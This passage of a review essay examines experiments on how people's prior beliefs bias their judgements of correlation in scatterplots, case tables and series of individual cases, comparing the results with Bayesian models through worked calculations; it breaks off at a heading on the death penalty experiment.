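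The beliefs also differ in how directly they predict the evidence. "Most patches in this context tilt clockwise" is a statement about frequency, so it predicts the next patch by itself. "Gun laws reduce crime" predicts what a particular graph will show only when combined with assumptions about which places the graph covers, what else differed between them and who chose the data. Two people who agree about gun laws can therefore expect the same graph to show different things.

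Medicine includes both kinds of belief. A radiologist who reads thousands of scans and later learns which patients were ill is much like the people in these experiments. A prior based on how common a disease is should make the radiologist's readings more accurate on average. A patient reading about a single drug trial has no comparable record to learn from, so relying on prior beliefs in a similar way might make the patient's reading less accurate.

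## Experiments in which people read scatterplots

Scatterplots let researchers study beliefs that people already hold while keeping much of the control of a vision experiment. But the researchers have to measure those beliefs, and most of these studies have done so only roughly.

### The same dots under different labels

Xiong and colleagues ran three online experiments and analysed data from 748 people. Everyone first studied seven example plots shown with their correct correlations, from −0.9 to 0.9, and made three practice estimates with feedback. They then used a slider from 0 to 1 to estimate the correlations in four plots with axes labelled "X" and "Y". The true correlation was 0.4 in two of the plots and 0.6 in the other two. After an unrelated task, people in the two main experiments saw the same four plots with real variables on the axes. The pairs were environmental regulations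 and air quality, gun ownership and violent crime, lawyers and rainfall, and the number of trees and the number of people whose names start with "T".

In the first main experiment, 295 people rated their beliefs after seeing all the plots, so the ratings could not have prompted their estimates, but the plots could have changed their beliefs. In the second, 300 people rated their beliefs before seeing any of the test plots, which removed that problem but meant the ratings could have prompted the estimates. For each plot, the researchers compared a person's estimate under the real labels with the same person's estimate under "X" and "Y". The difference rose by 0.024 for each extra point of agreement on the seven-point belief scale in the first experiment, and by 0.025 in the second. Since the slopes were nearly the same, neither problem explains the effect. The slope also did not differ reliably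 between topics, so the effect doesn't seem to require a controversial topic.

The unlabelled plots always came first, so that real topics could not influence the baseline, but estimates might have drifted over the session. To check for this, 153 people in the third experiment judged the plots twice with only letters on the axes, and the average estimates changed by no more than 0.03. The control is imperfect because the main experiments used only workers with a "Master" rating on the recruitment site and the control did not. But believers and doubters went through the same sequence, so drift alone would have shifted both groups' estimates equally and could not have produced the slope.

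The fixed order may also have made the effect smaller, because people had already judged the same dots before they saw the real labels. Xiong and colleagues suggest that readers may be less prone to bias if they form an impression of the data before the labels influence them. Every participant in their study had the chance to do this, so the effect could be larger for ordinary readers, who see the dots and the labels together.

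### The size of the effect

Xiong and colleagues summarize the effect as about 0.1 in either direction, but their slope implies less. Moving from 1 to 7 on the belief scale is six steps, and six times 0.024 is 0.14, or 0.07 on either side of the midpoint. A total range of 0.2 would need a slope of 0.033. The slope's standard error is 0.011, which allows a total range of anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with 0.2 without favouring it. (The paper's overall test of belief in the first experiment is stronger than this standard error suggests, so the real uncertainty may be smaller.)

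The average estimates also suggest that the effect is lopsided.

| Plot | Beliefs rated last: "X" and "Y" | Beliefs rated last: real labels | Beliefs rated first: "X" and "Y" | Beliefs rated first: real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, version one | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.4, version two | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.6, version one | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.6, version two | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

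Real labels lowered four of the eight average estimates by 0.07 to 0.13 and raised none by more than 0.03. Over all four plots, they lowered estimates by about 0.05. A line with the published slope through the average belief and the average shift gives rough figures for people with the most extreme beliefs. In the second experiment, people who fully agreed that two things were related would have overestimated by about 0.05, and people who fully disagreed would have underestimated by about 0.10. In the first experiment, the figures are about 0.03 and 0.12.

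The Bayesian model predicts a lopsided effect like this, because a prior further from the data shifts the estimate more. The plots had an average correlation of 0.5, so someone who expects no relationship is 0.5 away, while someone who expects 0.7 is only 0.2 away. If people instead reported a value from the favoured end of a plausible range, believers and doubters should shift by about the same amount. The lopsided effect is only weak evidence for the Bayesian account, though, because real labels may lower estimates for reasons unrelated to belief.

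### How much noise would justify the effect?

Suppose that a reader's prior is centred 0.3 above the correlation in the plot, and that the reader's estimate shifts by 0.1. The prior then has a third of the weight, so in the basic model

σ² / (σ₀² + σ²) = 1/3

which gives σ² = σ₀²/2, or σ = 0.71σ₀. The perceptual noise must be about 71% as large as the standard deviation of the prior.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Noise needed for a shift of 0.1 |
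|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |

The spread in estimates of the unlabelled plots, about 0.19, includes differences between people. Rensink (2016), in *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots*, offers a measure that avoids this problem. Twenty students saw pairs of unlabelled plots side by side and chose the one with the stronger correlation. The difference they needed in order to choose correctly 75% of the time was

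0.21 × (1/0.90 − r)

At r = 0.5, this difference is about 0.13. Each choice involves noise from two plots, so if the noise is normal and independent, dividing the difference by 0.674 × √2 gives the noise for a single plot, also about 0.13.

If the noise is between 0.13 and 0.19, Bayes' rule predicts a shift of 0.1 for a prior with a standard deviation between 0.19 and 0.27. A reader with such a prior would be 95% sure of the correlation only to within 0.4 or 0.5 in either direction, which seems reasonable for a plot of air quality in unnamed regions. The slope implies a shift of 0.07, which would require a somewhat wider prior, with a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.34.

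This calculation shows only that the effect could be rational, because the gap of 0.3 is an assumption. If the real gap were 0.5, the noise would need to be only half the standard deviation of the prior. If it were 0.1, a shift of 0.1 would mean that the reader had ignored the dots completely, which no finite amount of noise can justify.

Xiong and colleagues did not measure what correlation each person expected, how sure they were of it, or how noisily each person read plots. The agreement scale mixes the expected correlation with the person's confidence in it. Someone who is certain of a weak link between guns and crime might choose 6, and so might someone who vaguely suspects a strong one. If the first person expects a correlation of 0.2, then under Bayes' rule their belief should lower their estimate of a plot showing 0.5, even though they agree that the two are related.

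No plot had a correlation above 0.6, so the experiments also lacked a good test of a relationship stronger than believers expected. Data of this kind may allow another test, of whether people weight their beliefs as a Bayesian would. By Rensink's equation, people read stronger correlations more precisely, with noise of about 0.16 at r = 0.4 and 0.11 at r = 0.6. A Bayesian whose prior had a standard deviation of 0.2 would give that prior 38% of the weight when reading the weaker plot and 24% when reading the stronger one, so estimates should depend more on belief for the 0.4 plots. The published analysis doesn't compare the two sets of plots.

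The average standard deviation of people's answers rose slightly when the plots had real labels, from 0.19 to 0.21 in the first experiment and from 0.19 to 0.22 in the second. A Bayesian's repeated readings of one plot should vary less with a prior than without one, but differences between people's priors make their answers differ more from each other. Each person gave only one answer for each labelled plot, so the two effects can't be separated.

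Rensink also found that people performed similarly with 25 dots and with 100, so varying the number of dots is a more practical way to test whether they are describing the sample or the world.

### Biologists and p-values

Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, surveyed 623 biology researchers, showing them scatterplots with ambiguous relationships and changing only the labels. The researchers tended to see a stronger relationship when the labels led them to expect one. This effect was more common among inexperienced researchers and weaker among the most experienced.

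Hermer and colleagues suggest that experience in science may diminish researchers' Bayesian intuitions. However, experienced researchers could be just as Bayesian as beginners and may need a prior less because they read plots more precisely. They may also have learned to separate what a plot shows from what is true. Testing the same people on unlabelled plots would show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from precision.

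The survey also varied the p-value shown on the graph. A p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were none. Researchers at all levels of experience were more likely to report a strong result when the p-value was small. Hermer and colleagues treat this as an error-prone shortcut, because a p-value depends on sample size as well as the strength of the relationship. With 1,000 points, a correlation of only 0.06 gives a p-value of 0.05.

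A p-value is a useful clue to the strength of a correlation for a reader who can see roughly how many points there are. With 30 points, a p-value of 0.05 implies a correlation of about 0.36, and a p-value of 0.001 implies about 0.57. A reader who is unsure what the dots show could reasonably use this to adjust an estimate. As with the topic labels, the adjustment leads to errors in the experiment because the researchers changed the p-value without changing the data. Outside the experiment, it would also be a mistake to treat a small p-value as a sign of a strong relationship regardless of the sample size.

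### Where people look

Belief could influence an estimate by directing people's eyes to some dots rather than others. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which liberals looking at a graph of global temperatures focused more on the rising part, and conservatives more on how flat the line was overall. Chang, Malitek and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect with scatterplots in *Early Stage Eye-fixations Reveal Belief-Driven Bias in Correlation Perception*. They tracked the eyes of people judging plots with plausible, implausible or generic labels, then calculated the correlation among the points where each person's gaze had rested.

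These gaze-based correlations differed between the labels only in the first two seconds. Within five seconds they had levelled off near the true value under all three kinds of label. Implausible labels lowered the gaze-based correlation more than plausible ones did, which fits an effect of belief. But plausible labels also lowered it compared with "X" and "Y", although belief should have raised it. Real labels take longer to read than single letters, and this may have changed where people looked at first. Comparing plausible with implausible labels is therefore more informative than comparing either with the generic ones.

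He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment*, propose that people learn as well as possible from the points they attend to, and make errors because those points are a biased sample. They tested this in four eye-tracking experiments with 421 people. Their Bayesian model, given a record of where people had looked, accurately predicted the estimates and several known biases.

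In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Information sampling explains Bayesian learners' biases in correlation judgment*, Zhang, He and Bhatia (2022) showed 212 students plots of 100 dots for three seconds each. The students looked mostly at the middle of the cloud and tended to underestimate the correlation, especially when it was intermediate. In the model, readers mentally fit a straight line to the dots, giving less weight to dots further from where their eyes rest.

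A simplified case shows why looking at the middle lowers the estimate. Suppose that the dots form a normal cloud with the same spread in both directions, and that the reader looks only at its centre. If the weight of the dots falls off as a bell curve whose standard deviation is s times that of the cloud, the correlation among the weighted dots is

r / [1 + (1 − r²)/s²]

With s = 2, a true correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.08, 0.5 becomes 0.42, and 0.9 becomes 0.86. The error is largest at intermediate correlations, as in the experiments. The outer dots provide much of the evidence for a trend, so a reader who gives them less weight will see a weaker trend.

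The same reasoning could explain why Zhang and colleagues found more underestimation in plots stretched sideways than in tall ones, since the shape of a plot changes where people look. Xiong and colleagues' plots were about twice as wide as tall, yet their participants read the unlabelled ones almost correctly on average. They had trained on examples that showed the right answers, which may have taught them to compensate.

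The prior has little effect in this model. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated reader a prior for the slope of the line centred on 0.45, the average correlation in the experiment, with a standard deviation of 1. If all 100 dots counted fully, a prior that vague would receive less than 1% of the weight, and ordinary regression would give almost the same answer. The plots also had no topic labels, so readers had no subject to apply prior beliefs to. The model's success is therefore evidence that people efficiently use the dots they attend to, but not evidence about how they combine dots with beliefs.

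It does suggest that errors can arise before any reasoning begins. If a belief leads someone to look at dots that support it, their estimate will be biased even if they use those dots perfectly. If they then combine that estimate with the belief, the belief counts twice. Researchers could check for this by adding each person's eye movements to the model and testing whether belief predicts the remaining error.

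*Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* gives a reason not to put too much weight on individual dots. It analysed the responses of 3,943 people who judged whether noisy graphs went up or down. Adding points made no significant difference to response times, which suggests that people took in the whole cloud at once. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' model, in which dots away from the centre of gaze still have some influence, and judging a direction is easier than judging a strength. But it means that where someone looks is an incomplete record of what they have seen.

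### Remembering a plot and seeing it again

Malitek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, tested whether the bias persists after the plot is gone. Seventy participants read statements about pairs of variables, for example that workers with longer commutes tend to be more stressed. They rated their belief in each statement and predicted the correlation, then estimated the correlation shown in a scatterplot of the two variables. Later they drew the plot from memory and reported the correlation they remembered. Their initial estimates were biased towards their beliefs, and so were their drawings and remembered correlations.

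Asking people to predict the correlation is better than using an agreement scale, because it measures the centre of the prior on the same scale as the estimate. But the prediction could also give people a number to anchor on or stay consistent with. The drawings make it less likely that the whole bias comes from choosing a number, since people can draw dots without producing one, and half the participants would have drawn before reporting a number.

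Malitek and colleagues conclude that belief influences the memory of the plot itself. However, people with a faded but unbiased memory would also produce biased drawings if they used their beliefs to fill in what they had forgotten. Suppose that a plot shows a correlation of 0.5, a reader expects 0.8, and the prior gets a third of the weight, so the reader sees 0.6. If forgetting doubles the variance of the original reading, a Bayesian who goes back to that reading should give the prior half the weight and remember 0.65. A double updater, who stores 0.6 and then applies the prior again with a weight of a third, would remember 0.67. It would be hard to tell the two apart even with a precise measurement of how the bias grows.

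Seeing a plot again reduces the bias. *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation* (Malitek, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 64 people saw eight plots, four once and four three times, for five seconds each time. The bias was smaller for the repeated plots, especially among people with weaker beliefs. The second experiment, with 72 people, kept the total viewing time the same for both sets of plots, and repetition still reduced the bias.

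The basic model can explain this if each new look has fresh errors, while the error stays mostly the same during a single long look. With the values used above, the prior's weight falls from a third after one look to a seventh after three, so a shift of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.04, a reduction of 57%. For a reader whose prior is four times as precise, the prior's weight falls from two-thirds to two-fifths, a reduction of only 40%. This fits the finding that repetition helped most when beliefs were weak, provided that people with weaker beliefs were also less sure of them.

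Malitek and colleagues explain the result differently. They had found that where people looked predicted the size of the bias only in the first 1.5 seconds, and they propose that a belief can interact with what a person sees only during this period. Showing the plot three times gives the person three such periods. But if people's beliefs misdirected their eyes in the same way at every viewing, all three samples would be biased and the bias would not shrink. The explanation works only if later viewings begin differently, perhaps because people already have some idea of what the plot shows. Spacing might also help people remember the plots better, whatever they look at first.

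Chang and colleagues found that gaze-based correlations were close to the truth within five seconds, but people who had looked at plots for five seconds still gave biased estimates. If readers weighted every look equally, most of the bias caused by eye movements should have disappeared by then. Either the first looks count for more, as early images did in some of Lange and colleagues' experiments, or much of the bias arises after looking. The link between early gaze and bias fits both explanations, because people with firm beliefs might both look differently at first and rely more on their priors later. These three eye-tracking and memory studies have appeared as conference abstracts that report few effect sizes, so they are more useful for suggesting where the bias might arise than for testing whether it is too large.

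### Trends, clusters and explaining away

When a plot has more than one reasonable reading, a belief may affect which pattern people notice, as well as how strong they think it is. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, studied plots in which the dots could look like either a trend or a set of clusters. They asked ten people which pattern stood out more in each of 30 unlabelled plots, and kept nine for which five people chose each pattern. They then labelled these plots with pairs of variables that most people think are causally linked, such as study time and grades, or with pairs that most people think are not, such as travel time to school and grades. Some plots also used colour to show a third variable.

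Sixty online participants described what they saw in the plots. When the labels included a strongly believed causal link, 89% of the main observations were about a trend and 9% were about clusters. With the other labels, 31% were about a trend and 25% about clusters, and most of the rest were about outliers or the range of values. Participants used explicitly causal language in 34% of their responses to plots labeled with a believed causal link and in fewer than 3% of their responses to the others. The five-to-five votes came from only ten people, so the plots may not have been perfectly balanced. But the researchers used the same plots with both kinds of label, so an imbalance can't explain the differences.

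Prior beliefs could lead people to focus on clusters as well as trends. One plot showed grades against coffee consumption, with colour indicating whether students drank alcohol on weekdays. People expected alcohol to affect grades, and 12 of 20 main observations were about the coloured clusters. In three other plots, the researchers put blood pressure on the horizontal axis, where readers usually expect the cause, and alcohol consumption on the vertical axis. Everyone still described alcohol as affecting blood pressure.

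These results don't show that anyone misread a plot, because both patterns were present. The researchers asked for the main observation about the variables, which participants could take as a question about the plot or about the world. A reader who knows that engine power affects a car's price has a good reason to mention the trend first.

In separate interviews, ten people thought aloud as they looked at the plots. When a pattern fitted their beliefs, they usually accepted it and added details from their own knowledge, such as that the most expensive cars might be racing cars. Wang and colleagues call this contextualization. When a strong pattern appeared between variables that participants thought were unrelated, they tended to look for a reason to discount it, which Wang and colleagues call rationalization. One person who saw credit risk rise with savings suggested that the data came from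 people who liked taking risks. Others suggested that a variable was missing or that there were too few data points. All ten people both contextualized and rationalized at some point, and three refused to trust a plot at all.

Bayes' rule can produce both responses, although the word "rationalization" suggests a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks any plot has a 15% chance of being misleading, perhaps because of how someone chose the data. A clear trend has an 80% chance of appearing if the variables are really linked or the plot is misleading, and a 5% chance otherwise.

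| Plot | Belief in a real link: before | After | Belief that the plot is misleading: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine power and car price | 90% | 98% | 15% | 16% |
| Coffee and grades | 5% | 21% | 15% | 62% |

The reader starts with the same suspicion of both plots but ends up much more suspicious of the one about coffee. A surprising report lowers trust in its source by the same process. The participants who explained away odd patterns were also right to be suspicious. As the researchers told everyone at the end, none of the plots, including those people had accepted because they fitted their beliefs, showed a real relationship between the variables on the axes.

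However, this suspicion only weakens the evidence, so the reader's belief that coffee is linked to grades still rises from 5% to 21%. A reader with the same suspicion who ends at 5% or lower violates Bayes' rule. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people before and after they see the plot how likely they think a link is. Wang and colleagues recorded only what people said about the plots, and estimated the strength of their beliefs from other people's ratings.

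## Experiments with case tables and written studies

People read scatterplots by eye, so their estimates are always somewhat imprecise, and a prior can compensate for that. A table of counts doesn't have this problem because it shows the exact numbers. Beliefs still affect how people judge tables, as well as series of individual cases and summaries of research.

### The four-cell table

Many factual disputes come down to whether two things go together, such as a treatment and recovery. If each is either present or absent, four counts hold all the evidence. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, give this example:

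| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 15 (a) | 5 (b) |
| Not treated | 9 (c) | 3 (d) |

The usual measure of contingency, ΔP, is the rate of recovery with the treatment minus the rate without it:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 15/20 − 9/12 = 0

Another measure, the phi coefficient, is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

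It is also zero, because 15 × 3 equals 5 × 9. The treatment made no difference in this sample.

People often use simpler rules. In *A Rule Analysis of Judgments of Covariation Between Events*, Shaklee and Tucker (1980) inferred from students' patterns of right and wrong answers that the most common strategy was to compare the number of cases that fit a relationship (a + d) with the number that do not (b + c). In the example, this rule compares 18 with 14, so the treatment seems to help. The rule goes wrong because most patients were treated and most recovered, which makes cell a large whether or not the treatment works.

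Many experiments have also found that people give the most weight to cell a, where both things are present, and the least to cell d, where both are absent. ΔP and phi include no such preference, so psychologists long treated it as an error. McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that it makes sense for someone asking the world question. When two events are rare, seeing both is much stronger evidence that they are correlated than seeing neither. Suppose that each event occurs in 10% of cases, and the reader wants to know whether they have a correlation of 0.5 or none. Both events occur together in 5.5% of cases if they are correlated and 1% if they are not, a likelihood ratio of 5.5. Neither occurs in 85.5% of cases if they are correlated and 81% if they are not, a ratio of 1.06.

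This account predicts that the preference should reverse when absence is rare. McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested this by showing people records about students. Some records stated whether each student was emotionally disturbed and had dropped out, while others gave the same facts as whether each student was emotionally healthy and had graduated. Most people in both groups chose the disturbed student who dropped out as the most informative case, although this was a "no/no" case for the second group. With unfamiliar labels, such as "genotype A", people chose the "yes/yes" case whichever wording they saw.

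Knowledge of what is rare influenced even ratings of how strong the relationship was in a given table, although the question was only about the data in that table. When people judge tables, they seem to unintentionally answer a question about the world in general, which makes it harder to tell whether they have misread the data.

### Illusory correlation

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws a human figure and a psychologist looks for signs of the patient's problems in it. Chapman and Chapman (1967) investigated why clinicians kept seeing relationships between drawings and symptoms. As McKenzie and Mikkelsen recount, the Chapmans showed people with no clinical training 45 drawings, each paired at random with statements about the symptoms of the patient who had supposedly made it. The participants reported the same relationships that clinicians did, for example that suspicious patients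 draw people with unusual eyes. Some reported a positive relationship even when the Chapmans had arranged the pairs to make it negative. In a second study, published in 1969, strong preconceptions also kept people from noticing real relationships that they didn't expect.

A Bayesian could report a positive relationship after seeing a negative one. If the prior is centred on a correlation of 0.5 and the cases suggest −0.3, the estimate is positive whenever the prior has more than 37.5% of the weight. That much weight could be reasonable after viewing 45 drawings one at a time and judging them from memory. The finding does more damage to the clinicians' claim to expertise than to the Bayesian account. People with no clinical practice had the same beliefs and saw the same patterns in random pairs, which weakens any defence of the clinicians' prior based on their years of practice. Their colleagues'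 agreement adds little evidence either, because those colleagues shared the same preconception.

People also form priors from the experimental setting. Peterson (1980), whom McKenzie and Mikkelsen cite, suspected that participants report relationships in random data because they assume an experimenter wouldn't show them unrelated things. When participants were told in the instructions that there might be no relationship, they were much more likely to report none.

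### Judging with and without a theory

*Informal covariation assessment* (Jennings, Amabile and Ross, 2013; chapter first published in 1982) compared judgements based on data with judgements based on theories. In the data-based tasks, people judged relationships about which they had no expectations, such as those between pairs of numbers or between the heights of men and their walking sticks. They gave low ratings until the correlation was very strong. In the theory-based tasks, people had no data and estimated how strongly familiar traits or behaviours go together, and their estimates tended to be too high.

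The contrast suggests that people are too cautious when they have only data and overconfident when they have only a theory. But the low ratings depend partly on how people interpret the scale. Someone who takes strength to mean the share of variation that one variable accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, would correctly rate a correlation of 0.5 at 25 out of 100. Participants in Xiong and colleagues' scatterplot study, who had trained on plots with known correlations, estimated correlations of 0.4 and 0.6 accurately on average.

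Alloy and Tabachnik (1984) reviewed research on how people and animals combine data with expectations. They concluded that judgement depends on the relative strength of the two. People are sensitive to the data when they have no relevant expectations or when the data agree with them. When strong expectations conflict with clear data, people usually follow their expectations. This is roughly what precision weighting predicts. Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, report that Alloy and Tabachnik also thought people who expect a relationship overestimate how many cases they have seen in cells a and d, and underestimate cells b and c. Bayes' rule does not support this further claim. If people then combine the distorted counts with the same expectation, they count the expectation twice.

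McKenzie and Mikkelsen also object to the review's distinction between accuracy (matching ΔP or phi) and rationality (using what one already knows). Using a reasonably good prior makes people more accurate when they are trying to learn about the world.

Wright and Murphy (1984) provided evidence that prior theories can help people judge data. Their participants estimated correlations more accurately, and a few outlying cases misled them less, when the variables had meaningful names rather than abstract ones. Expectations can help in this way because they help a reader decide whether an odd case is a recording error or part of the pattern.

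Billman, Bornstein and Richards (1992), in *Effects of Expectancy on Assessing Covariation in Data*, pointed out that this comparison mixes the effect of prior beliefs with the effect of how easy the variables are to remember. A reader may find "hours of sleep" and "number of colds" easier to remember than "X" and "Y", whatever the reader believes about how they are related. Billman and colleagues therefore gave 48 undergraduates only meaningful variables. For each of 12 pairs, students said whether they expected a positive relationship, a negative one or none, or did not know. They then saw two lists of 15 cases for each pair, one with a correlation of zero and the other with a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. For half the pairs they rated each list, and for the other half they chose the list with the stronger relationship.

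In Billman and colleagues' study, students who expected a positive or negative relationship shifted their ratings in that direction. These students, and those who did not know what to expect, still rated positive data 34 to 47 points above negative data on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference was only 14 points among students who believed the variables were unrelated. Ratings were best when students had no opinion, which counts against the idea that any theory is better than none. This result does not show that Wright and Murphy's finding was wrong, because Billman and colleagues had no abstract labels for comparison.

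In the basic Bayesian model, a firm prior centred on zero shrinks all estimates towards zero. If students with no opinion gave the data nearly all the weight, the drop to 14 points means that students who expected no relationship gave about 60% to 70% of the weight to their prior. Yarritu and Matute describe a similar result from Fugelsang and Thompson, whose participants responded less to contingency when the proposed cause was implausible.

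Students who gave compressed ratings may still have noticed the difference between the lists. When they had to choose the stronger list, those who expected no relationship were right 73% of the time, compared with 57% for those with no opinion and 53% for those who expected a positive or negative relationship. Guessing would give 50%. Billman and colleagues conclude that belief had most of its effect when students turned an impression into a number.

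The model can also explain part of this pattern. Someone who expects a correlation of 0.5 and gives that expectation 30% of the weight will read a list with a correlation of −0.5 as −0.20 and a list with no correlation as 0.15, so the two will look almost equally strong. A prior centred on zero doesn't create this problem, so this bias doesn't explain why students with no opinion did so poorly. The low scores suggest that most students could barely read the lists, and under Bayes' rule, people should rely heavily on their prior beliefs when their readings are that noisy.

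### Biased reading of cases that show no relationship

Outside the laboratory, people more often meet cases one at a time than in a table. In *Self-truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, Zhang and Dai (2023) gave some people summary tables and let others view individual cases until they felt ready to judge. Those who viewed individual cases judged the same relationships to be weaker, apparently because they remembered the counts of the four types of case as more alike than they were. However, Zhang and Dai cite earlier studies in which people saw a nonexistent relationship when they viewed cases one at a time but not when they viewed a table.

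Psychologists call this second error a causal illusion, and they study it with series in which ΔP is zero. Blanco, Gómez-Fortes and Matute (2018), in *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, used such series to test the effect of political beliefs. Participants played a journalist investigating the government of an imaginary country. In each of 40 cases, they learned whether the government had carried out an unspecified action, and then whether the indicators of a city's success had improved. The indicators improved in 16 of 20 cases with the action and in 16 of 20 without it. Everyone saw two series, one about a left-wing government and one about a right-wing government, and after each they rated the effect of the government's actions from 0 to 100.

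Average ratings were between 51 and 59, although the correct answer for the sample was zero. Participants' political orientation also affected their ratings. In an experiment with British participants, the researchers estimated that someone near the left end of the political scale would rate the left-wing government 12 points higher than the right-wing one, while someone near the right end would rate it 28 points lower. In an earlier, smaller experiment in Spain, the estimated difference on the left was 20 points, but the expected reversal on the right was not statistically reliable. The Spanish sample had few right-wing participants.

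The researchers had fixed the cases, so people with opposed views must have read the same evidence differently or reported it differently. Whether they made a mistake depends on the question they thought they were answering. Forty cases with no contingency don't establish that the actions had no effect. With 20 cases on each side and success rates of 80%, the standard error of ΔP is

√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.13

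If someone expected a government they trusted to raise the success rate by 0.2, and their prior also had a standard deviation of 0.13, they should still believe in an effect of 0.1. A prior about political parties can therefore justify some difference between left and right, but it can't easily justify ratings above 50 on both sides. Those ratings probably reflect the many cases in which an action and an improvement happened together.

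Other participants saw series in which the indicators got worse. If beliefs about competence fully explained the effect, people should have blamed the party they opposed. In Britain, people near the left end rated the right-wing government's actions as about 10 points more responsible, but people near the right end showed no clear difference. Orientation did not significantly change the gap between the two ratings in either country. The effect may be stronger when people credit their own side than when they blame the other, which would fit a role for wishes as well as expectations.

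### Biased sampling of cases

In everyday life, people's choices also affect which cases they see. Yarritu and Matute studied this by letting 51 internet users decide whether to give a fictitious medicine to each of 100 patients. Recovery had an 80% chance with or without it. Before starting, half the participants read that eight of ten patients who had taken the medicine recovered, and the other half read that eight of ten who had not taken it recovered. Both statements matched the actual recovery rate, but they created different expectations.

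Participants who had read about treated patients gave the medicine 74% of the time and rated its effectiveness at 65 out of 100. The others gave it 45% of the time and rated it at 45. When the researchers accounted for how often each person gave the medicine, the effect of the initial statement on the ratings fell from 20 points to almost nothing.

A second experiment tested this explanation with 114 people who only watched. The computer gave the medicine to either 80% or 50% of the patients, regardless of what participants expected. People who saw more treated patients again thought the medicine worked better, but the initial statement had no significant effect. In this task, expectations influenced judgement by changing which cases people saw.

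A lopsided sample creates an illusion only when people also use a poor rule to read the cases. Giving the medicine to more patients leaves the expected value of ΔP at zero and only makes the estimate less precise, because there are fewer untreated patients for comparison. The table shows what typical participants in the first experiment would conclude if they used the rule of comparing a + d with b + c.

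| Patients treated | a | b | c | d | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 of 100 | 59 | 15 | 21 | 5 | 64 | 36 |
| 45 of 100 | 36 | 9 | 44 | 11 | 47 | 53 |

Recovery rates are the same in every group, but the rule makes the medicine look useful to the first participant and slightly harmful to the second. People who gave the medicine to everyone had no evidence about untreated patients, so ΔP was undefined and they had nothing to correct their expectation with.

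Sampling may also help explain why some people believe in the paranormal. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, gave 64 psychology students a questionnaire about beliefs such as witchcraft and precognition, and two tasks in which they could give a medicine to 40 patients. One medicine was useless: 75% of patients recovered with or without it. The other raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%. Students with stronger paranormal beliefs gave the useless medicine more often (a correlation of 0.39) and thought it more effective (0.28). Their more frequent use of the medicine statistically accounted for their higher opinion of it. Paranormal beliefs had no detectable relationship with judgements of the medicine that worked.

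The believers recognized a real effect as well as the other students did, and they did not call everything effective. However, the study can't show whether a habit of testing only one side leads to paranormal beliefs or whether both come from something else. The students also had no prior belief about the medicine, so this is evidence about a general way of gathering information rather than about defending a particular belief.

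Yarritu and Matute's second experiment seems to conflict with the political experiments, because expectations had no clear effect when the cases were fixed. The strength of the prior may explain the difference. A report about ten patients carries about a tenth as much information as the 100 cases that followed, so it should have had little effect on a Bayesian's final judgment. Political beliefs rest on years of experience and argument, and often come with a wish for one side to succeed.

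### Motivated numeracy

A printed table removes both sampling and memory as explanations. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table and asked which conclusion the data supported. For some the table was about a skin cream and a rash, and for others it was about banning concealed handguns and crime. The numbers were always the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that the correct answer favoured the ban in one version and opposed it in another. This is the version that opposed it:

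| | Crime decreased | Crime increased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 223 of 298 cities with a ban (74.8%) and in 107 of 128 cities without one (83.6%). ΔP is −0.09, so cities with a ban did worse. Readers who look only at the largest number, 223, may wrongly conclude that cities with a ban did better. Comparing a + d with b + c gives the same wrong answer, by 244 to 182.

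People with better numerical skills were more often right about the skin cream. On gun control, people were more often right when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was largest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people use their skill selectively: they accept a first impression if it suits them, and otherwise do the division and discover that it was wrong.

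The claim about numeracy matters most for a Bayesian account. Someone who is bad at arithmetic has a reason to use a prior even when answering a simple question about a table, because a surprising answer may mean they have made a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a study will favour a ban, but they calculate that this one does not. If their calculations are right 60% of the time, the odds are still 2 to 1 that the study favours the ban. If they are right 95% of the time, the odds are more than 6 to 1 that it does not. Prior beliefs should therefore matter less to people who are better with numbers, and a finding that they matter more would be hard to reconcile with a Bayesian account.

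Later, larger studies have not supported the finding. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis in advance and did not reproduce the extra polarization among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no link in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. The original experiment divided its participants by topic, version, politics and numeracy, which left few people in the groups that mattered most. People may still read tables in a way that suits their politics, but there is no longer good reason to think that skill with numbers makes this worse.

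### The death penalty experiment

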